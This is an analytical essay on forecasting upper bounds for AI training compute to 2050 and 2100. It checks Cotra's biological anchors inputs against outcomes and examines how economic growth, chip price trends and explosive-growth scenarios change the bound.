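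Commenters on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* disagree about how much the timing of the forecasts excuses the forecasters. One points out that they answered before ChatGPT or any solid information about GPT-4 was available. Another replies that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing, and that GPT-3 had since shown that larger models worked better.

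Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters' hardware forecast for 2024, 7e17 FLOP per dollar, was much too low, because Epoch AI had estimated 4.2e18 for the best GPUs by 2023. But Epoch AI's estimate is about what a bare H100 would deliver at peak speed. The forecast was only slightly below the more realistic figure of 1e18.

The doubling time of 4.1 years was a clearer mistake, since most price records for AI chips show a doubling time of 1.7 to 2.5 years. Some forecasters used outdated data and unknowingly predicted that future computation would cost more than it already did. Others expected physical limits, a war over Taiwan or scarce materials to slow progress. These remain reasons for doubt about 2050, but they did not slow the growth of FLOP per dollar before 2026.

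Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did better over a shorter period. Their median forecast for the first deadline of the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* was about 17,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5e24 FLOP, and the result was 13,500 petaflop/s-days.

Another question, Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run*, is about the largest run before the first year in which world output jumps by 30%. The estimate is 1.9e30 FLOP, about 2,000 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. Cotra's path reaches that level in about 2038. The estimate is weak evidence for any particular year because only nine people had contributed to it, and each had to judge both when such a jump might happen and how fast compute would grow.

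### Cotra's inputs six years later

The table compares Cotra's 2020 path and the other forecasts with estimates of what happened.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run's cost, 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |
| Cotra, 2020 | FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 4e17 | about 1e18 | 2.5 times too low |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run's compute, 2025 | 4e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | 1.25 times too low |
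| Superforecasters, 2022 | Largest run's cost, 2024 | $35 million | about $390 million | 11 times too low |
| Experts, 2022 | Largest run's cost, 2024 | $60 million | about $390 million | 6.5 times too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | FLOP per dollar, 2024 | 7e17 | about 1e18 | 1.4 times too low |
| Cottier, 2023 | Largest run's cost, 2025 | $380 million | $490 million | 1.3 times too low |

Cotra's compute forecast was accurate because its errors in cost and price nearly cancelled out. It is still close for 2026, when it gives 7.5e26 FLOP and Astra used an estimated 9.4e26. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives only about 4e25 for the same year.

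Not all of Cotra's later corrections improved the forecasts. The 2022 revision to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar is almost four times too high by the H100 calculation. After technology shares fell, Cotra also judged a $1 billion run by 2025 to be a little less likely, which was a change in the right direction. Hadshar's guess for 2025 was $650 million, halfway between Cotra's main forecast and a conservative one of $300 million.

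The spending forecast was less accurate in its early years. Cotra expected a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Cotra thought companies might have unreleased models that cost two to eight times as much as the published ones, which would explain some of the gap, but no such model from that period has become known.

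### Algorithmic progress

Cotra also forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying physical compute by this efficiency gain gives effective compute. The gain affects forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability, but not upper bounds on physical compute.

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecasting record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The review also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's work by modeling how AI could speed up AI research. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements.

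| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. On these figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

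Cotra's spending forecast looks more accurate up to 2025 than afterwards. It rises from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which is growth of 2.2 to 2.7 times a year, and Cottier and colleagues later measured 2.4. From 2025 on, Cotra forecast that spending would grow only 1.4 times a year and physical compute 1.9 times. If training costs keep growing at the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI reports, the forecast will soon be far too low. The increase from Grok 4 to Astra was closer to Cotra's rate, but it covers only 14 months.

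Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general abilities. That adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet had become easy and later research found faster gains on harder tasks.

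The measured rate is disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls much faster. A commenter there thinks 60x is too high but 3x is too low for this kind of progress. Cotra's 1.3x is lower than all of these estimates.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any cognitive work people do, moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved the date only to late 2034, but Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing models could automate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part of such a forecast is estimating how much compute general intelligence requires, which Cotra "got seriously wrong". This criticism does not apply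 to Cotra's forecasts of cost and price.

### Testing a forecast for 2100

The largest training run still costs about 1/400 of Cotra's spending cap, and a dollar buys about a millionth of the FLOP that Cotra sets as the maximum. Accurate forecasts for 2025 and 2026 therefore provide almost no evidence about these two limits, which set the bound for 2100.

They also provide little evidence about long-run growth rates. If FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year instead of 32%, the difference after three years is a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of FLOP per dollar. After 50 years it is a factor of about 430.

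The superforecasters' cost path for 2050 is already too low, and it could still prove right only if spending on the largest runs fell and stayed down.

A forecaster's record on other questions is little help in deciding whom to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviewed 38 tournament questions with known answers and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their views on the risks of the coming century. Neither individual forecasters nor the group medians beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

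The same review found that superforecasters had, on average, given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI made on four tests, while experts in the field had given it 24.6%. The tournament's participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

The large overestimates came from extending the 3.4-month doubling trend. Most other large errors in AI forecasts since 2020 have been underestimates, which are more serious for an upper bound.

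## How economic growth and chip costs change the bound

Cotra set the inputs to her path in 2020. Updating them to late 2026 values barely changes the bound, but changing one assumption about economic growth or chip prices can shift it by several orders of magnitude.

### The bound from late-2026 inputs

The baseline keeps four of Cotra's assumptions: 3% economic growth, spending of 1% of US GDP, FLOP per dollar that doubles every 2.5 years, and a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar. It starts in 2026 with a US GDP of $30 trillion and the H100 figure of 1e18 FLOP per dollar. That figure is based on amortised cost, so the baseline assumes that others will pay to use the hardware after the run.

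| Step | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of growth since 2026 | 24 | 74 |
| Growth of US GDP | 1.03^24 = 2.03 | 1.03^74 = 8.9 |
| US GDP | $61 trillion | $267 trillion |
| Budget for the run (1%) | $610 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| FLOP per dollar before the ceiling | 7.8e20 | 8.1e26 |
| FLOP per dollar after the ceiling | 7.8e20 | 1e24 |
| **Bound** | **4.7e32 FLOP** | **2.7e36 FLOP** |

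Cotra's own path gives bounds of about 2e32 FLOP for 2050 and 2.4e36 FLOP for 2100. The 2050 bound has roughly doubled because computation is cheaper than Cotra expected. The 2100 bound has hardly changed because both paths reach the same ceiling.

The 2050 figure is about 500,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra, and it looks physically possible. If world energy supply keeps growing at 1.4% a year, a run of that size using 1% of the 2050 supply would need chips about 40 times as efficient as the H100, and conventional chips could probably reach about 200 times. The run would also need larger batches or faster links between chips, since today's communication delays would limit a nine-month run to about 2e32 FLOP.

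The 2100 figure is harder to justify because it is over 30 times what conventional chips could do with 1% of the world's energy that year, even using 4-bit arithmetic.

### Growth at familiar rates

| Growth per year | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Output in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 540 | 270,000,000 |

Most long-run projections fall within the first three rows. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) fits a statistical model to income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It filters out short swings such as business cycles, and lets each country's income drift slowly towards or away from a shared world trend. The model predicts that world income per head will grow 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the rate is between 1.1%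 and 3.0%. For the United States, that range is 0.7% to 2.6%.

Over 74 years, income per head would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the low end of the US range and 6.7 at the high end. The two results differ by a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about chip prices. The range leaves out population growth, but total GDP would still grow 3% a year only if income per head grew near the top of the range or the population grew quickly. Cotra's rate is therefore fairly generous for a future with ordinary growth.

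Müller and colleagues also tested the model on past data. When they used only data up to 1977, its forecasts for individual countries were too optimistic. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range relative to the world trend. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.

Other projections are lower still. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, survey the literature and find general agreement that growth in world income per head will keep slowing in the coming decades. The reasons include ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. If US GDP grew only 1% a year, the 2100 bound would fall by 0.6 orders of magnitude.

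### Growth driven by AI

All of these projections assume an economy that depends on human workers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) considers what would happen if AI could replace them, and estimates about a 30% chance that world output grows by more than 30% in some year before 2100.

Davidson's argument starts with the history of growth in world output, which first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. One explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could do human work would restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them.

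Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They express the feedback loop in two equations:

- **Output:** Y = A·K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers.
- **Technology:** the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−φ)·I^λ, where I is research spending. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

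Growth speeds up over time if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Based on US productivity data, λ/φ is probably about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. If doubling every machine and AI worker doubles output, β is 1 and the condition is easily met. If scarce land or energy limits output, β could be below 0.68.

Their second argument doesn't need any technological progress. It asks how cheap an AI worker has to be for the economy to grow 30% a year just by building more of them:

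**cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000**

Here, s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware able to match a human brain, at 1e15 FLOP/s, costs $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% is enough. They assume a chip speed twice what an H100 reaches in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. At the H100's ordinary speed, the hardware costs $30,000 and the required savings rate is about 32%, although newer chips have since made up roughly that difference. If matching the brain takes 1e16 FLOP/s, the condition fails at 2023 prices, because the economy would have to save all its output.

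Even partial automation could have a large effect. In a third model, AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people divide their work among the remaining 10%. Under an intermediate assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, output rises 100-fold. That is growth of 26% a year if it takes 20 years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50.

The size of this jump depends on whether physical capital and technology can also grow. In the model behind Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited AI labour raises GDP only about fourfold if both stay fixed. A fourfold rise would add 0.6 orders of magnitude to the compute bound, and a 100-fold rise would add two.

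Critics doubt that growth will speed up this much. According to Davidson, the economist William Nordhaus used seven tests to look for early signs in US data up to 2014. On five of them, the economy didn't appear to be heading towards explosive growth. On the other two, explosive growth would arrive around 2100 if current trends continued. Philippe Aghion and colleagues show that one essential task that nobody can automate could hold back the whole economy.

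Davidson accepts that these objections have some force, and considers explosive growth unlikely before about 2040. In a survey of growth experts Davidson cites, the average forecast was that income per head would grow 2.1% a year, and every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth to 2100 would average less than 5%. But the survey didn't mention advanced AI or cover outcomes the experts thought very unlikely.

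A probability of 30% or 50% is a judgement, since nobody has observed an economy with AI workers. But even a 5% chance would be too large to ignore when setting an upper bound.

### When a run raises the budget for the next one

The formula treats GDP as independent of AI. But if a large run produces a model that does a lot of useful work, that model raises the economic output that pays for the next run. Fixing growth at 3% assumes that models trained within the bound will have little effect on the economy, which is doubtful for a run 500,000 times the size of Astra's.

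Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, includes this loop:

1. The economy invests part of its output in chips, chip research and better algorithms.
2. These determine how much effective compute is available, and the economy divides it between training and running models.
3. A larger training run lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More compute for running models provides more AI workers for each task.
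4. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into step 1.

Suppose the economy grows 3% a year until 2040 and 30% a year afterwards. By 2050, output would be 21 times its 2026 level, compared with twice if growth stayed at 3%, and the compute bound would be ten times as high. A bound that assumes 3% growth is therefore reliable only if AI doesn't speed up the economy.

*GATE* also includes a force that works against the loop. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more per chip, because factories and equipment take time to build. If x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the cost of each unit by:

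**((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x**

Expanding the world's stock of AI computing power by a tenth costs 1.3 times the basic price per unit, and doubling it costs ten times the basic price. This price increase looks too steep for recent years, when the stock more than doubled annually and the price of an H100 fell slightly. Nvidia's large margin may already include part of this scarcity cost. Still, a sudden jump in the budget would buy less than a proportional increase in compute.

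The simulation may also overstate the loop because it assumes a planner who invests for everyone's benefit. Real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they have less reason to invest. *GATE* has an optional setting that reduces investment to account for this.

### Where fast growth would stop

Growth of 30% a year can't last forever, and Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* shows that even 2% a year can't. At 2%, the economy would be 3e70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 1e70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within about 250 years.

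This limit is too distant to affect a bound for 2100, since 30% annual growth until then multiplies output by only 2.7e8. The Earth imposes much closer limits. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to grow about 1,000-fold, and that there is about 100 times as much habitable land as built-up land. Without gains in efficiency, output could therefore grow 100- to 1,000-fold, which takes 18 to 26 years at 30% a year.

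Ignoring these limits gives absurd results. A 30% growth rate that lasted until 2100 would raise the baseline budget to $8e19 and the bound to 8e43 FLOP. A run that large would use over a thousand times the energy the Earth gives off in a year, at the efficiency that Cotra's ceiling requires.

If growth instead stops when output is 1,000 times today's, 1% of US GDP is $300 trillion and the 2100 bound is 3e38 FLOP. Energy limits give similar results. If energy supply also grows to 1,000 times today's, 1% of a year's supply would power about 8e37 FLOP at the same efficiency. *GATE* limits all the world's computing to 2e38 FLOP a year by assuming that highly efficient conventional chips use 1% of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. A bound of about 1e38 FLOP is therefore more reasonable than 8e43 for a century that includes explosive growth.

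Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* discusses the objection that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material or energy. GDP could then pass 1,000 times its present level, but the energy limit on compute wouldn't rise. Above a certain size, a larger economy would only bid up the price of electricity.

### Doubling times and ceilings

Estimates based on past chip prices and on forecasts have FLOP per dollar doubling every 1.7 to 4.1 years. The shortest doubling time comes from Epoch AI's trend for 2023 to 2025, and the longest is the superforecasters' median.

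| Doubling time | FLOP per dollar in 2050 | Gain by 2100 with no ceiling | Reaches 1e22 | Reaches 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 1.8e22 | 1e13 | 2049 | 2060 |
| 2.5 years | 7.8e20 | 8e8 | 2059 | 2076 |
| 4.1 years | 5.8e19 | 3e5 | 2080 | 2108 |

With no ceiling, the fastest and slowest paths differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude in 2050 and 7.7 in 2100. The fastest path reaches 1e31 FLOP per dollar by 2100. At $0.05 per kWh, that is almost 6,000 times as many FLOP as a dollar of electricity could power in any computer that erases information, so this path must hit some ceiling before then.

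With a ceiling of 1e22 FLOP per dollar, which is close to the limit for conventional chips in 16-bit arithmetic, all three paths reach the ceiling before 2100 and give the same bound, 2.7e34 FLOP. With a ceiling of 1e24, the two faster paths give 2.7e36 FLOP and the slowest gives 7e35.

The doubling time matters much more for 2050, even if we consider only the statistical uncertainty in one trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and the 2050 results for those two values differ by a factor of about 100.

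Progress may also slow before it reaches the ceiling. In *GATE*, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so it has halved by the time chips are halfway there. If the baseline included this slowdown, with growth starting at 32% a year and a ceiling of 1e24, it would give 2e20 FLOP per dollar in 2050 and 4e22 in 2100. This would lower the bounds for those years by 0.6 and 1.4 orders of magnitude, respectively. The slowdown is left out of the baseline so that the bounds err on the high side.

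### Lower margins and rising costs

If a buyer could get chips at production cost, the same money would buy about 1.9 times as much computation. This would raise the 2050 bound by 0.3 orders of magnitude. FLOP per dollar would reach 1e24 in about 2074 instead of 2076, and the 2100 bound would not change.

A lasting rise in costs would lower the bound. If scarce memory or more expensive factories permanently halved the FLOP that a dollar buys, the 2050 bound would fall by 0.3 orders of magnitude and the baseline would reach its ceiling 2.5 years later. If costs instead kept rising, and slowed the growth of FLOP per dollar from 32% to about 26% a year, the 2050 bound would fall by 0.5 orders of magnitude. FLOP per dollar would then reach 1e24 in about 2086, still before 2100.

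Expensive chips could affect the 2100 bound only by lowering the ceiling on FLOP per dollar. A ceiling based on electricity costs applies only if chips are almost free, but electricity is now only about 1% of the cost of computation on an H100. If hardware still accounted for the other 99%, computers that could perform 1e24 FLOP on a dollar of electricity would deliver only 1e22 FLOP per dollar overall. The effect of chip costs on the 2100 bound therefore depends on whether hardware becomes cheap compared with the electricity it uses.

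### The assumptions compared

The bound is proportional to the spending share. A share of 0.1% gives a budget of $61 billion in 2050, and 10% gives $6.1 trillion. Total world output would be about $240 trillion if the world economy also grows by 3% a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the effect in orders of magnitude.

| Change from the baseline | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
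| **Economic growth** | | |
| 2% a year | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 30% a year from 2040, up to 1,000 times today's output | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| 30% a year from 2026, with no limit | +2.4 | +7.5 |
| **Growth of FLOP per dollar** | | |
| Doubles every 1.7 years | +1.4 | 0 |
| Doubles every 4.1 years | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| **Ceiling on FLOP per dollar** | | |
| 1e22 | 0 | −2.0 |
| No ceiling | 0 | +2.9 |
| **Spending share** | | |
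| 0.1% of US GDP | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10% of US GDP | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| All of world output | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| **Chip costs** | | |
| Chips sold at production cost | +0.3 | 0 |
| All costs double permanently | −0.3 | 0 |

The spending share changes the 2050 bound the most, by 3.6 orders of magnitude, but only because the table includes all of world output. Without that row, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar matters most (2.5 orders of magnitude), followed by the spending share (2.0) and economic growth (1.1 if explosive growth starts in 2040). Profit margins matter much less, and the ceiling has no effect.

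For 2100, the ceiling has the widest range, at 4.9 orders of magnitude. Economic growth is second at 2.4, if output stops growing at 1,000 times today's level. The spending share is third at 2.0, again excluding the case where all of world output is spent. The doubling time drops to 0.6. Growth would have the widest range only if it continued at 30% a year until 2100, which the Earth's energy supply rules out.

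Ordinary differences in economic growth, such as 2% versus 3%, barely change the bound in either year, but someone who takes explosive growth seriously needs a different one.

### Combining several uncertain inputs

Choosing the highest value for every input gives a very safe bound, but it can make the bound unrealistically high. For 2100, the bound is 4e53 FLOP if the run uses all of world output after 74 years of 30% annual growth, and FLOP per dollar doubles every 1.7 years with no ceiling. Even at Landauer's limit, such a run would use more energy than the Sun gives off in a year.

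The problem remains when each value is possible on its own. Suppose that four inputs to the 2050 bound are independent, and that each has a 90% chance of lying within these distances of its baseline value:

- the spending share, within a factor of 10 (1 order of magnitude);
- the growth of FLOP per dollar up to 2050, within a factor of 18 (1.25 orders);
- the starting price, within a factor of 3 (0.5 orders);
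- the growth of GDP up to 2050, within a factor of 1.6 (0.2 orders).

Adding the upper ends of the four inputs' ranges raises the bound by 2.95 orders of magnitude, to 4e35 FLOP. But each input has only a 5% chance of exceeding its upper end, so if the inputs are independent, the chance that all four do is one in 160,000.

The alternative is to draw a random value for each input, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. In most draws, a high value for one input is multiplied by an average or low value for another. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product is the square root of the sum of the squared spreads of the inputs, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The top of the 90% range is then 2e34 FLOP, almost 20 times lower than the result of multiplying the extremes.

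*GATE* sets the range for its physical limit by combining extreme values of two inputs, efficiency and energy. The low end, 8.6e34 FLOP a year, assumes a pessimistic efficiency for conventional chips and today's energy use. The high end, 5e41, assumes an optimistic efficiency and all the energy the Earth receives. The range spans 6.8 orders of magnitude. If the two inputs were independent and each input's range covered about 95% of its plausible values, a 95% range for the limit would span only about 4.9 orders of magnitude.

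Treating these inputs as independent is a strong assumption, since some of them probably rise together. If AI proves very valuable, economic growth speeds up, investors and governments accept spending a larger share of output on computing, and chip designers have more money for research. A richer world could also afford to spend a larger share. If output were 1,000 times today's, people could spend 99% of it on computing and still have ten times today's output for everything else.

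However, the *Takeoff speeds report* notes that large demand for AI chips could push their prices back up, as it did with chip rental prices in 2026. A high spending share would then tend to come with fewer FLOP per dollar.

In the four-input example, a correlation of 0.5 between the spending share and the growth of FLOP per dollar widens the range from ±1.7 to ±2.0 orders of magnitude, while a correlation of −0.5 narrows it to ±1.3. Nobody has good data on even the sign of this correlation. It may also change over time, because a surge in demand raises prices for a few years and then funds the factories and research that lower them.

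The same problem affects the probability of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that several objections to it depend on one unknown, how much a few tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest of the economy. With five objections that each have a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all five are wrong is 33% if they are independent, but 80% if they are all right or wrong together.

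The top of a sampled 90% range has a 5% chance of being too low, even if every input distribution is right, so it is not a strict upper bound. A limit meant to hold in almost any future should use a higher percentile. It should also include explosive growth as a separate scenario, since a bell curve centred on 3% growth would assign it almost no probability.

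## What a compute bound implies about future AI

If training some kind of AI takes more compute than anyone could buy, scaling up existing methods won't produce it. Forecasters calculate compute bounds mainly to draw inferences like this one. To do so, they also have to estimate how much compute such an AI would require, and published estimates differ by 13 orders of magnitude.

### Cotra's biological anchors

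Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into producing a brain. The question has several reasonable answers, and Cotra used six, called biological anchors, which Epoch AI summarises. All six assume 2020 algorithms.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 1e27 FLOP. This seemed too low to Cotra, because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The figure also implied a good chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, would already produce transformative AI. Cotra therefore used a median of 1e28 FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. It assumes that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a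 nematode worm, which gives a median of 1e41 FLOP.

Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing speed:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. The horizon length is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon length might be the length of the sentence. The number of data points depends on the number of parameters.

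Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty and used three ranges: up to 1,000 subjective seconds (17 minutes), up to a million (12 days) and up to a billion (32 years). Each step multiplies the compute requirement by about 300. The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

### An estimate from scaling laws

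Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, propose a method that doesn't depend on biology. It uses a scaling law that predicts a language model's loss, or error in predicting text, from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become, and the other constants come from experiments. The last two terms measure how much the model's text differs from human text. As they shrink, a judge has to read more before telling the two apart. If an expert still couldn't tell them apart after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, the model could presumably write a competent paper. A model might do good research without writing like a person, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute required.

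Barnett used this reasoning in 2023 to reach a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP for transformative AI with 2022 algorithms, and a reasonable hard upper bound of about 1e40 FLOP. The constants come from ordinary internet text, so they may not hold for scientific reasoning. Research also requires experiments, which a model can't learn to replace just by imitating papers.

### Which estimates fall within the bound

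The recomputed bound for 2100 is about 1e34 FLOP if the ceiling is near the limits of conventional chips, and about 1e36 FLOP if Cotra's ceiling is used. The table compares the requirement estimates with both bounds.

| Estimate | FLOP required | Cotra's weight | Within 1e34? | Within 1e36? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% | Yes | Yes |
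| Genome | 1e33 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | No | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% | No | No |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | No | No |
| Barnett, central range | 1e30 to 1e35 | – | Mostly | Yes |
| Barnett, hard upper bound | 1e40 | – | No | No |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Anchors with 30% of the weight have medians below 1e34 FLOP, and anchors with 60% have medians below 1e36 FLOP.

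An estimate above the bound doesn't show that transformative AI is unaffordable. Barnett's 1e40 FLOP should be enough, but the true requirement could be far lower. An argument that compute will delay transformative AI needs an estimate of the minimum required, which is much harder to establish. The human brain suggests that any such minimum is low, since Forethought estimates that a person learns with about 1e24 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra used. The counterargument is that evolution had already done a great deal of searching to produce a brain that learns so efficiently, and the evolution anchor tries to count that search.

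### Effective compute

Better algorithms raise effective compute even when physical compute stays the same, so a limit on FLOP doesn't determine what a model can do. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year since 2020, the 9.4e26 FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 7e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Epoch AI puts the yearly gain from better algorithms at threefold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got a similar figure from the prices customers paid to run models between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps those prices close to cost. After dividing out the fall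 in hardware prices, they found a gain of about threefold a year.

This is indirect evidence about training, because a developer can make a small model that is cheap to run by training it on a large model's output, which doesn't make the large model any cheaper to train. The price trend also varied with difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

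How long such gains can continue is a separate question. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 more orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes 1e24 FLOP.
2. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP and that each of its operations would be about as useful as one of the brain's. Matching the brain would then bring a gain of five orders.
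3. The brain isn't the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders.

GPT-6 Astra used about a hundredth of the compute that Forethought assumed. Substituting the estimate for Astra reduces the first gap to three orders of magnitude and the total to between 7 and 13. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the range for the third step is largely a matter of judgement.

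Even the low end would change what a compute bound implies. The next table gives the approximate year when 1% of US GDP would pay for each anchor's median, under the baseline assumptions about economic growth and chip prices. The last two columns include algorithmic gains from 2020 on.

| Anchor | No algorithmic progress | 1.3 times a year (Cotra) | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Already | Already | Already |
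| Short horizon | 2045 | 2033 | Already |
| Genome | 2052 | 2037 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 2064 | 2043 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | After 2100 | 2054 | 2034 |
| Evolution | After 2100 | 2070 | 2040 |

These are the earliest dates possible under the budget, and developers may spend less. The dates before about 2030 are probably too early, because the world doesn't yet have enough AI chips to supply the compute that 1% of US GDP could theoretically buy. Later dates depend on algorithms continuing to improve at the same rate. Reaching the evolution anchor by 2040 would require a further gain of about six million times.

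Cotra's own forecast also included algorithmic progress, at the slower rate and with a separate cap for each anchor. It put the probability of transformative AI at about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### Does the forecast just assume cheaper chips?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mainly repackages the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the falling price of computation. If that price falls for long enough, any compute requirement becomes affordable, even that of rerunning evolution. Scott Alexander replies in the Astral Codex Ten review that this is one background assumption among many, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date.

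Nostalgebraist's point is strong for 2100 if algorithms don't improve. If FLOP per dollar stayed at 1e18, 1% of US GDP in 2100 would buy 2.7e30 FLOP, enough for only the lifetime anchor. Cheaper chips account for the entire millionfold increase from there to the baseline bound. If algorithms improve threefold each year, chip prices matter much less, and freezing them at today's level would delay the evolution anchor only from 2040 to 2044. Nostalgebraist had also questioned, almost as an aside, Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which proved to be the model's largest error.

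Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) argued that Cotra's final forecast left out much of the uncertainty because it used single values for future chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Barnett also expected the price of computation to halve only every three to four years, or more slowly still, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. Most records of AI chip prices since then show halving times of 1.7 to 2.5 years, so the criticism of the hardware milestones hasn't held up so far.

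The first criticism is more durable, but it can also support earlier dates. Barnett thought that correcting both problems would make the forecast wider and later. One reader replied that more uncertainty also raises the chance of very early arrival, so people should consider transformative AI by 2030 more likely.

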